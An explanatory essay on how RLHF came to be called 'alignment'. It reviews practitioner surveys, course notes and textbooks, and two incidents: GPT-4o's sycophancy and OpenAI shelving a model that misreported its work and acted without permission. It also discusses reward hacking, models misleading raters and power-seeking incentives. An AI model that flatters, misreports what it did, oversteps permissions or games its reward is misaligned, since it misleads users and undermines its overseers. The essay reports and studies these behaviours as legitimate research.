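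Their idea of safety comes from the engineering of aircraft and other dangerous systems. In that field, safety is a property of the whole system of machines, users, rules and institutions, and engineers can't verify it without stating what the machine should and shouldn't do. A general-purpose chatbot has no such statement, because people may use it for anything. The critics call this problem "the curse of flexibility", a term from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and conclude that developers should stop building and relying on large general-purpose models.

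The people Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues criticise could reply that calling RLHF "insufficient" is a weak criticism, because its inventors said the same. Ouyang and colleagues had written that alignment techniques were no panacea. The criticism does apply to what companies told customers. It also uses "safety" in another sense, since Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues are mostly concerned with accidents, misplaced trust and the imposition of one culture's values on others. They say little about AI with hostile goals, so someone who resolved all their objections might still not have addressed the problem that worries MIRI.

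### A first step

In his January 2023 essay on the effects of RLHF research, Christiano wrote that the simplest plausible strategy for alignment was to have people evaluate an AI's actions and train it to take the ones they rate highly. He didn't defend RLHF as a solution. He expected simple versions to run into serious problems, but thought researchers would find those problems hard to study until somebody had the simple version working.

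In an exchange about InstructGPT, he said developers had been deploying models so plainly unaligned that the word barely applied to them. They were now moving to models that were misaligned for two more interesting reasons: people make mistakes when they evaluate outputs, and some decisions matter so much that good average performance isn't enough. He thought these were also the main things InstructGPT had in common with a model that might try to kill people. But he said the leftover tendency to copy patterns from web text would fade as models improved, and he tried to discourage safety researchers from working on it.

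His opponent in that exchange accepted that InstructGPT was more capable than GPT-3 but not that it was more aligned, because nobody could say what either model was trying to do. Worse, the opponent argued, companies now had an easy way to train away visible problems while the underlying ones remained, so obvious failures would become rarer just as models got better at understanding and deceiving people. Christiano replied that GPT-3 often wasn't trying to do what the user wanted, and that InstructGPT mostly was, "to the extent that it is trying to do anything at all". He conceded that the model wasn't smart enough for every such distinction to make sense.

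That concession matters to anyone using his definition. If InstructGPT barely had intentions, calling it intent-aligned was a generous description of its outputs, which were all that OpenAI's customers could observe.

Leike's case for RLHF was more practical. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* reports his argument that alignment and capabilities research are not always opposed, because many advances in capability will also help with alignment. OpenAI planned to push human feedback as far as it would go, then use AI systems to help people evaluate harder work, and eventually have AI do much of the alignment research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay criticizing how few people were working on the problem, agrees that RLHF works "pretty well for current models" but says everyone working on the method accepts that it probably won't scale to superhuman ones.

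*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* agrees with Leike about the overlap but argues that it makes things worse. If an unaligned system is far easier to build than an aligned one, advances that help with both will mostly bring the unaligned one sooner. The plan also requires OpenAI to tell whether the alignment research its AI produced was any good, but judging work that people can't easily check is the problem the research was meant to solve.

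Even so, "partial alignment" seems a fair description of RLHF as Christiano and Leike understood it. They said what the other parts of alignment were and why those would be harder. But engineers who learned about RLHF from a course or a software library usually weren't told that more steps were needed.

### Which faults can RLHF fix?

The survey by Casper and colleagues gives the clearest account of the other parts. It lists 23 problems and labels 13 of them tractable and 10 fundamental, meaning that RLHF cannot fully solve them. Lambert thought many of the labels were wrong, and the survey itself describes the distinction as soft. For instance, it counts raters' careless mistakes as tractable because developers can reduce them, though not eliminate them.

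One of the fundamental problems is that comparisons don't record how much better one answer is. Suppose that action A is always worth 1 to a rater. Action B is worth 10, but the rater notices this only 40% of the time and otherwise thinks it worth nothing. The rater will choose A in 60% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model that fits those choices must satisfy

$$\sigma(s_A - s_B) = 0.6, \qquad s_A - s_B = \log\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

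The reward model therefore scores A above B, even though B averages 4 on the rater's own patchy assessments. More comparisons of the same kind would only reinforce the wrong ranking.

The popular explanations had named more of the fundamental problems than one might expect:

| Problem | Label | Who had told practitioners about it |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback is expensive, so developers trade quality against cost | Fundamental | Hugging Face, AWS, Ustalov, Wolfe |
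| A single reward model can't represent people who disagree | Fundamental | Hugging Face, Rytting, Yang |
| Models exploit errors in the reward model | Fundamental | Hugging Face, AWS, Cho, Mu |
| Reinforcement learning is unstable | Tractable | Wolfe |
| Outputs lose variety | Tractable | Karpathy |
| People misjudge difficult work, and models can mislead them (two problems) | Fundamental | Mu, Yang |
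| A model can learn the wrong goal even from correct rewards | Fundamental | BlueDot Impact |
| Models have an incentive to seek power | Fundamental | Lambert, in passing |

But explanations for a wide audience tended to present the fundamental problems as manageable. Hugging Face and AWS, for example, offered the drift penalty as the answer to reward hacking, while Casper and colleagues treat it as a way to reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

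The wrong-goal problem is the furthest from what the tutorials taught. Even with perfect raters and a perfect reward model, a model can learn a harmful goal if it earns the same rewards as the intended one throughout training, and the difference may appear only after release. An ordinary chatbot could show a mild version of the power-seeking problem, because a model that scores badly on difficult questions has an incentive to steer people away from asking them.

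Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is useful but that nobody should rely on it alone. They recommend combining several safety measures that have different weaknesses. They admit that this may be hard, because many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general and other methods may share them.

### What a good assistant is evidence of

The participants in the dispute disagree about whether success at instruction-following and helpfulness is evidence of how a much more capable system would behave. Most of them could have agreed on a vocabulary quickly.

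Christiano argued that if people supervise a model well, it will probably behave well on average in situations like those it was trained on, and the evidence up to then seemed to support him. In *Defining alignment research*, Ngo explains that good average behaviour does little to reassure safety researchers because they worry about a model's worst behaviour, which may be very rare and may occur mainly where the model predicts that nobody will notice. A model that handles 9,999 out of 10,000 requests perfectly will win almost any comparison, whatever it does with the remaining one. Ngo considers it an open question how much methods for finding and fixing the worst behaviour of present models will help with more capable ones.

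People also disagree about who predicted what. In 2014 Bostrom thought it hopeless to write a goal like human happiness directly into code. Developers can now give a language model such a goal in English, and the model will mostly interpret it sensibly. Some people conclude that much of the old problem has gone. People at MIRI answer that they always expected AI to *understand* human values, and that the difficulty was getting it to act on them. One participant in the forum discussions since 2019 finds this too convenient, and remembers people making firmer assumptions at the time, which they have since forgotten or played down.

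Good AI assistants seem to be evidence against the old worry that people couldn't communicate their real objectives to a machine. But they are very little evidence about motive, since a model that seeks only approval will also give good answers wherever people can check. This is why *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* treats "assurance", or finding out whether an AI is trustworthy, as a separate problem that may be harder than alignment. According to the essay, when a company calls its model aligned, it means that the model seems aligned to the company.

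To distinguish a model that aims to help from one that aims for approval, researchers need tasks where the experimenters can see mistakes that the raters can't. Wen and colleagues set up such an experiment in 2024, so it mattered a great deal that their reward model never received the story.

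## What surveys, interviews and learners' notes show practitioners believed

Nobody seems to have asked a large group of machine-learning engineers what they think RLHF achieves. Surveys have measured how much AI researchers worry about catastrophe and how well they know the vocabulary of AI safety, but most respondents worked at universities. The evidence about engineers who learned RLHF from courses and software libraries comes mainly from small subgroups in these surveys and a few sets of public study notes.

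### Who knows the terms

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) comes closest to measuring what practitioners believed. (P(doom) is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people and got 111 replies. Most invitations went to researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and about 100 went to doctoral students. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship programme that also funded the work. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, about 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

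Respondents rated how well they knew four safety terms: the alignment problem, scalable oversight, instrumental convergence and coherent extrapolated volition. Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI on work that people can't judge unaided. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal to aim AI at what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. The first and last columns below are from Field, and the middle one is the remainder.

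| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a little | Know a fair amount or know it well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 19% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 15% | 8% |

Field's abstract reports that only 21% of respondents "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which doesn't match these figures. The 21% are those who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it, so the share who had heard of it must be higher still.

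Not knowing a term is also weak evidence of not knowing the idea. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, the textbook name for training a model to make as few errors as possible on its training data, though many of them presumably train models this way every week. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, although most of them barely knew the term for the argument behind that claim.

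Two thirds of respondents said they knew at least a little about "the AI alignment problem", but this may overstate their understanding, because they rated their own familiarity and nobody tested it. An engineer who had learned from AWS that an aligned model is helpful, honest and harmless could truthfully have ticked "know it well". Field didn't ask about RLHF, so we can't tell from the survey whether respondents thought RLHF solved the alignment problem, or which problem they took that term to mean.

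### What the industry group can tell us

Field also asked for agreement with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average scores for five of them:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
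| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The industry column almost certainly describes only 14 people, so it is weak evidence that engineers were more relaxed than academics about catastrophe. The percentages Field gives for each profession fit a total of 86 people, not 111, and 16.3% of 86 is 14. Every average in the column is also a whole number divided by 14.

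That is too few to support the comparison. Across all respondents, the scores for the first statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. If the industry group varied about as much, the standard error of its average is

$$\frac{1.19}{\sqrt{14}} \approx 0.32$$

The range within two standard errors of 3.57 is about 2.9 to 4.2, which includes both the academics' average and the neutral midpoint of 3. The score of 3.50 on "tools without their own goals" is similarly uncertain. The 14 also don't appear to hold safety work in contempt, since they disagreed more than any other group with the claim that it wastes time.

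The results for the whole sample are more reliable. In that sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. Someone can consistently think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to look into it, so one question isn't enough to sort practitioners into believers and sceptics.

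Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well thought that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. However, people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, and the sample includes safety researchers, who know the terms and work on AI risks. Some of the correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

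Field's own experiment gives little support to the explanation. Each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about powerful technology, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention catastrophe. None of the passages changed opinions much. But a course involves far more than five minutes of reading, so the experiment doesn't rule out that longer exposure would change minds.

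### Before ChatGPT

In February and March 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, the researcher Vael Gates interviewed 97 people about the risks of advanced AI. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. About two thirds worked in academia and a little over a fifth in industry. Most (76%) had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates wrote in the discussion under *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most interviewees hadn't thought much about the future beyond 50 years.

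Gates then presented them with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. One example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money. At some point in the conversation 55 people called the argument valid, and 30 of those had never heard of AI alignment. People who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument, so in this group, too, not knowing the term was a poor guide to what people would think once someone explained the idea.

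Opinion differed between the two fields that RLHF brought together. More than 60% of interviewees in reinforcement learning accepted the argument, compared with fewer than half in natural language processing. Both groups were small. The difference may come from experience, because reinforcement learning researchers have often seen a system exploit a badly chosen reward.

Some of those who rejected the argument expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem. Others thought developers would catch faults in testing or choose the objective well enough. A well-behaved chatbot might easily have seemed to confirm these views. Nobody knows whether it did, because the follow-up with interviewees took place five or six months after the interviews, before ChatGPT came out.

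The interviews have other limits. Gates didn't ask everyone every question, and sometimes skipped one that seemed likely to frustrate the person. A helper sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody systematically checked the sorting. Field later drew up the nine statements from objections raised in 42 of the interviews, which may be why none of the statements mentions RLHF.

Two months after Gates finished, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who publish on natural language processing. The 327 respondents from the target group were about 5% of those eligible, and 22% of them worked in industry. About 58% agreed that understanding artificial general intelligence and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for the field, and 36% found it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at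 least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Some who disagreed with the latter wrote that they would have accepted a milder comparison than nuclear war.

None of the survey's 32 agree-or-disagree statements mentions alignment or training on human feedback. The team had looked for issues that the community often discussed and publicly disagreed about, so the omission suggests that neither subject was yet a major controversy among language researchers. Six months later, ChatGPT, which was built on both, made them famous.

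Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to guess how their peers would answer. On average, respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. If specialists can misjudge their colleagues this badly, the most popular blog posts and tutorials are an unreliable guide to what their readers thought.

Gates's interviews and Field's survey together show that the term "AI alignment" had spread. In early 2022, fewer than half of Gates's interviewees had heard of it. By the time of Field's survey, 70% of the academics knew at least a little about the alignment problem. Both groups came largely from the same conferences, and both may have been unusually interested in the subject, since they chose to accept an invitation to take part. Neither source shows what people understood the term to mean.

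### Prompted and unprompted worries

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked researchers directly about alignment. The research organisation AI Impacts ran it in autumn 2023, contacting people who had published at any of six leading venues. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. Some questions began with a summary of Russell's argument that a very advanced AI would carry out a request to the letter, even if the result wasn't what the person intended.

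After reading a description of Russell's problem, 54% of respondents called it very important or one of the most important problems in the field, and 57% said it was harder than other problems in AI. They didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on now than other problems. The difficulty rating is the best evidence against the idea that researchers considered alignment finished once ChatGPT appeared, since people don't usually rate a solved problem as harder than unsolved ones. But respondents were rating a problem the survey had chosen for them, so someone could call Russell's problem hard and elsewhere describe a fine-tuned chatbot as aligned without noticing any tension.

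Grace and colleagues also asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Some respondents saw the examples used in earlier surveys, such as work on existential risk and on making algorithms easier to interpret. Others saw a list that also included reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers didn't differ significantly, which bears on how loosely researchers used the word "safety". Overall, 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but that figure can't show how many were thinking of catastrophe and how many of bias.

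The estimates of extinction risk, which drew most of the attention, depended on how the question was worded. The median answer was 5% when the question was about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and 10% when it was about people's inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. Different people answered the two versions, and mentioning control evidently made the danger easier to imagine.

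Of the 671 respondents who answered a question about this, 55% also attributed concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can consistently hold that alignment is hard, that extinction has a 5% chance and that most public alarm is ill-informed. An engineer who heard only the last opinion from a colleague would get the wrong idea of the colleague's other two views.

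Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to take the survey discussed in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. She guessed in the article that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities of disaster treats them as forecasters and leaves no room for them to describe the risks in their own terms.

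O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in June and July 2024. They invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into about 50 categories. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation. Alignment and control had 4.0%, and existential risk had 3.4%, a smaller share than hype.

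These results don't contradict those from AI Impacts as much as they seem to. A person who names misinformation as the top worry may still think extinction has a 5% chance, but the survey team didn't ask about that. The open-ended question is a better measure of what researchers think of unprompted, which for most of them was neither extinction nor alignment. It is a poor measure of what they would say about alignment if asked. The survey team also chose the categories. They counted false output under "misinformation" or "performance", although toxic or false output is an alignment problem by the definition in the AWS course.

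Respondents who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, about half of the total, were more likely than the others to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%). Respondents in companies were somewhat more likely than those at universities to name hype (7% against 4%), and more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI.

### Developers who build on other people's models

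In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), Gao, Zahedi and colleagues studied practitioners who build software on models someone else trained, a group much closer to the audience for RLHF tutorials. They interviewed 16 practitioners for about an hour each and surveyed 86 more.

The developers were concerned about data, the model's behaviour, and misuse. Gao and colleagues found that developers were generally well aware of possible failures but took precautions inconsistently, especially early on, when preparing a project and choosing a model. A supplier's assurance that a model is "aligned" would matter most at that stage, and some developers reported relying on outside parties. But developers also complained of poor documentation and a lack of guidelines, which would explain careless choices even if they had no false beliefs about alignment.

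The study can't show that these developers dismissed catastrophic risk, because Gao and colleagues limited it to failures that cause immediate harm and excluded existential threats. Other surveys of practitioners have different purposes. The 2025 edition of the *State of Production ML reports*, for instance, uses 135 responses from people who deploy and run machine-learning systems to describe their tools, infrastructure and organisational practices.

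### What learners wrote down

Study notes are the most direct evidence of what people took from an explanation of RLHF, because the writer chooses what to keep. Three people who took the AWS and DeepLearning.AI course posted their notes online.

In notes from June 2023, Huang, a data scientist with a background in atmospheric science, summarised RLHF in one line, with an arrow from an instruction-tuned model to RLHF and another from RLHF to a "human-aligned LLM". Below it, Huang listed the aims of being helpful and relevant, minimising harm and avoiding dangerous topics. The next three headings, on collecting human feedback, training the reward model and running the reinforcement learning, contain only the placeholder "back later". The notes therefore name the result but leave out the steps where labellers' mistakes enter. Huang did write about reward hacking, but described it as something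 that makes the language worse.

*Notes from course*, by a developer writing as Yuval, describes the whole procedure. It says that the reward model measures "the degree of alignment with human preferences", and that developers check the finished "alignment" by comparing the model's average reward before and after. Yuval adds that the details of PPO are complex but that nobody needs to know them to use it. That is true of PPO, but someone who took the same attitude to the reward model could not tell whether a model had improved or had only learned to produce answers that score well.

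MiraMira (2024) wrote the shortest notes, *Week 3 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Class Notes*. MiraMira first asks whether a model's answers are helpful, honest and harmless, and recommends RLHF to reduce toxicity if they aren't. The first step is to choose a model and "define your model alignment criterion (ex. helpfulness)". Alignment here means meeting whatever criterion the developer chooses. MiraMira notes that a model can score highly without meeting the criterion, and says that penalizing drift from the original model avoids this.

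All three writers use "aligned" in the sense of helpfulness tuning, and none of them mentions catastrophic risk. The course evidently conveyed its definition accurately, but the notes don't show that the writers believed it was the only one. People taking notes write down what the teacher covers, and a developer could copy out "human-aligned" while privately finding the phrase inflated. The three are also not typical, because they reached the last week of a course that most people probably didn't finish and were willing to publish their work. Learners who were confused or unconvinced had little reason to publish anything.

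A fourth set of notes, from September 2023, suggests that learners' sources affected what they believed. Its writer had read the InstructGPT paper by Ouyang and colleagues instead of taking a course, and calls alignment subjective and hard to define. The writer responds to the claim that alignment research aims at human values by asking "Whose values?", and answers that they were those of the labellers and the people instructing them. The writer concludes that OpenAI had aligned a model to one group of people for one application, which is almost exactly what the paper says.

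This careful reader still took alignment to be a way of making models more useful. The reader converted the training compute into time on a single A100 chip, about 32 years for GPT-3 and 192 days for InstructGPT, and concluded that alignment is a more efficient way to make a model more helpful than further pretraining.

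## Teaching, vocabulary and release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 Nathan Lambert, who had co-written Hugging Face's 2022 guide, posted a full version of his textbook on RLHF. In the abstract, he calls the method an important "technical and storytelling tool" for deploying new machine-learning systems. The guide had made a very different claim, that RLHF had begun to align models with complex human values. Other teachers changed their vocabulary much less. OpenAI, meanwhile, came to use alignment tests to decide whether to release a finished model to the public.

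### Post-training

Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT came out, "RLHF" meant everything developers did to a model after pretraining. He now calls this work post-training and divides it into instruction fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and DPO) and reinforcement fine-tuning. Reinforcement fine-tuning is the newest of the three and improves a model on tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems.

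The main advantage of the term "post-training" over "alignment" is that it describes only when the training happens. An engineer can call a model post-trained without claiming that it shares anyone's values.

Lambert has also changed his view on two points since his early explanations. In the 2022 guide, he and his co-authors presented the drift penalty as the standard fix for a model that exploits its reward model. He now calls over-optimisation a problem that "RLHF can never fully solve", because a learned reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. In July 2023 he relayed the theory that Llama 2-Chat refused harmless questions because Meta ran RLHF for too long, but in the book he considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for such refusals. Companies also wrote guidelines for their training data, which set the balance between safety and other abilities, and the finished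 models differed somewhat from what the companies had aimed for.

This is close to Christiano's distinction between being able to control a model and choosing what to do with that control. Lambert points to OpenAI's published Model Spec as a way to tell the two apart in practice. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so a developer who runs into a refusal can check whether OpenAI intended it.

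Lambert thinks people associate post-training with safety less than they used to. He points to "character training", which Anthropic introduced with its Claude 3 models to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. Anthropic classed it as "alignment finetuning", but Lambert takes it as the strongest sign that RLHF has left its philosophical motives behind. He thinks companies probably value RLHF in this role as "a performance tool, rather than a safety one".

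Lambert still describes RLHF as a way to study how people can get complex human values into the systems they use, and he expects its alignment goals to matter more again as those systems spread. His main example of misalignment is sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. He now treats alignment as something RLHF may or may not achieve, which is more careful than using the word as the name of a training stage.

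Manning has since become the book's publisher. In its overview of the first chapter, it keeps the post-training framework and explains that RLHF mainly changes the style, tone and format of answers. But Manning also says RLHF became important because of the challenge of making models "more useful, safe, and responsive to people". Engineers deciding whether to buy the book still find safety and ease of use in one phrase, as Lambert's audience did on a slide in March 2023.

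### What other teachers call alignment

Tong Xiao and Jingbo Zhu kept the older word "alignment" in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, which they first posted in January 2025 and last revised in October 2026. They divide building a model into two stages, pretraining and alignment. They note that in language research "alignment" used to mean matching the words of, say, a Chinese sentence to those of its English translation. Researchers now use it more broadly to mean bringing a model's output into line with human expectations, with the ultimate goal of making the model helpful and safe.

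Xiao and Zhu's chapter then separates instruction alignment from human preference alignment. This comes close to the first two senses of "alignment" and is clearer than the AWS course, which did not distinguish them. But the chapter also links instruction alignment to imitation, and preference alignment usually to reinforcement learning. That division doesn't match how OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, which involved both methods.

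They add that developers can see prompting as a "training-free form of alignment", so by this definition writing a better prompt counts as aligning a model. They also place weak-to-strong generalisation under instruction alignment, in the same part of the book as getting a model to summarise an article about daylight saving time. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the study of how a weaker supervisor might train a stronger model, and it comes from research on supervising superhuman AI.

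In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a lecture for engineering students in Hong Kong, Po (2026) presents a "Three-Step Blueprint for Human Alignment". Pretraining produces a "base model", supervised fine-tuning an "instruct model" and preference training an "aligned model". Po calls the last two steps "post-training", using the newer term alongside the older "alignment". One reason he gives for going on to RLHF is that supervised fine-tuning fails to capture "abstract human values like empathy or ethical reasoning".

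Po does warn about reward hacking, and one slide describes the reward model as representing goodness according to humans, "(allegedly)". He lists unnatural, sycophantic and gibberish text as results of reward hacking, and offers the drift penalty as protection against "catastrophic over-optimization". The penalty works well against gibberish but much less well against flattery, which is fluent and may have pleased the raters.

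*Lecture 4 Post-Training and Safety Alignment* (Wang, 2025) is from a course on the safety of generative AI at the University of California San Diego. Wang opens with Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and asks what could go wrong if someone orders a robot to develop a cure for cancer. He also asks whose values an AI should have, and whether people agree on any. He then covers RLHF, the same method with AI feedback, DPO and supervised fine-tuning, noting that these are "not just for safety" but also improve instruction-following and reasoning.

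The note is a useful correction for students on a safety course. But the slides contain no argument that methods for tuning a chatbot would also work on the robot, though Wang may have given one aloud. A student revising from the slides could easily think the second half of the lecture answers the first.

### What 281 papers meant by alignment

Researchers use the word "alignment" no more consistently than teachers do. In *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (July 2026), Dönmez and Falenska reviewed papers on whether AI behaves in socially desirable ways, which they call sociotechnical alignment. They started with 37,260 English abstracts published between 2022 and 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research. They searched for abstracts with at least two keywords, such as "alignment", "feedback" and "moral", which left 1,089, and then removed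 plainly unrelated topics, which left 790. Three annotators read every remaining title and abstract and judged 497 papers to be about alignment. Of these, 281 had a social side and dealt with text.

The annotators wrote down what each paper was trying to align. Their most frequent label was "underspecified", for abstracts that didn't make this clear. They also reported that papers used key terms such as "values", "safety" and "fairness" in substantially different ways. Dönmez and Falenska then sorted the papers by topic with software and grouped the results:

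| How the papers treat alignment | Papers | What a better-aligned model does |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising for preferences | 75 | Gives answers that score higher on preference data |
| Values, morals and culture | 66 | Responds more like a given population, or as a moral theory recommends |
| Bias and fairness | 45 | Treats demographic or political groups more equally |
| Safety constraints | 32 | Refuses or answers safely, even when users try to trick it |
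| Personalisation | 25 | Suits a particular user |
| Several languages | 21 | Behaves well in languages other than the one it was tuned in |
| Factual reliability | 17 | Stays accurate and consistent through a conversation |

A model could improve on any row while getting worse on another. For example, it may suit a particular user better by agreeing with that user's mistakes.

The safety papers often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited the people who would use the model. Dönmez and Falenska recommend that researchers who measure only general preferences avoid stronger terms such as "human values" unless they can justify them. The 2022 Hugging Face guide and most of the 2023 courses would not have met this recommendation.

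The review is better evidence that researchers write loosely than that their thinking is confused, because abstracts are short and a paper may define its target later. Dönmez and Falenska closely read all the papers on values, morals and culture, but only a selection of the rest. The lack of a group on catastrophic risk means little, because the annotators kept only papers with a social focus and the archive covers one research community.

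### Almeida on what should follow RLHF

At the 2026 AI Engineer World's Fair, Diogo Almeida, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper, asked an audience of engineers who knew what RLHF was. So many raised their hands that he skipped most of his explanation. People who attend a talk with RLHF in its title are not typical engineers, but in December 2022 few engineers outside three laboratories could have described the method from experience.

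In his talk *What's next after RLHF?*, Almeida (2026) asks why companies still employ people to make simple customer-service decisions when AI systems solve open problems in mathematics. He explains this by distinguishing assistance from automation. An assistant's job is to please its user, and RLHF trains for that directly. Automation runs on a server nobody watches, where pleasing people doesn't help.

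He adds that however wrong such models are, "they will look right". A reward model can easily detect and penalise visible doubt, so training pushes a model towards confidence. In his example, from a social-media post, someone sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises, asked for an opinion of the music, and got a reply about its eerie atmosphere. On tasks with a source text, InstructGPT invented information about half as often as GPT-3, so Almeida's claim that invented facts are intrinsic to optimising for preferences goes too far as a comparison with untuned models.

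Percy Liang's warning, which Mu passed on to Stanford students in 2023, was much the same. But Almeida never uses the words "alignment" or "safety", and his objection to RLHF is that it makes unreliable software. He says his team at OpenAI "basically invented post-training", although the paper he co-wrote there presented the same work as alignment research.

He proposes a new kind of training that aims for calibrated decisions, meaning that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. His company, TypeSafe, is developing it, but he gave no method or results. If it works, it would help with the honest mistakes that bother his audience. It would also remove the person who currently checks the output, and a system can be well calibrated about its answers while pursuing the wrong goal. The talk didn't cover the third sense of alignment, which matters most when software runs unattended.

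### Thumbs up for flattery

Almeida's complaint fits OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 fairly well. The update combined the new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks with better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

A new signal doesn't need much weight to do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 2.0 on the main signal and 0 on clicks, while a flattering one scores 1.5 and 3.0. If clicks have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the flattering answer earns the higher reward when

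$$1.5(1-w) + 3w > 2(1-w)$$

which is true once $w$ is above 1/7, or about 14%. The numbers are invented, but they show how a signal that is "often useful", as OpenAI describes the clicks, can reverse which answer wins.

OpenAI's tests had the same gap. No test before launch measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec discouraged it and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured deception and invented facts, but mainly to track progress. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

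Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and trial users are happy. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some releases, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known faults.

This case concerns the second sense, a helpful and honest assistant. The flattery also came from a small version of the oversight problem, because users rewarded answers that were bad for them. Practitioners heard it described in several vocabularies. In his blog post *2nd May 2025*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". OpenAI promised in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to "realign the model's behavior".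 DeepLearning.AI, which had co-produced the AWS course, attributed the flattery to lapses in quality control "during the alignment process" in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

That last phrase suggests that somebody carried out a sound process carelessly. But by OpenAI's account, the model had learned what the new mixture of rewards trained it to do. The mistakes were choosing those rewards and trusting tests that couldn't detect the result.

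### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did badly on alignment tests (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). It was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

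The opening sentence of IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) describes the model's two faults without using the word "alignment", and it tells readers more than calling the model misaligned would.

Both faults fall under the first two senses, since they concern following instructions and being honest with the user. They also matter for the third, because people can stop a dangerous system only if they know what it is doing, and a system that waits for permission gives them a chance to refuse. Still, an agent that oversteps and then misreports its actions would be a bad product even if nobody worried about catastrophe. The decision shows that OpenAI will give up a more capable model over such faults, but not whether safety or product quality mattered more.

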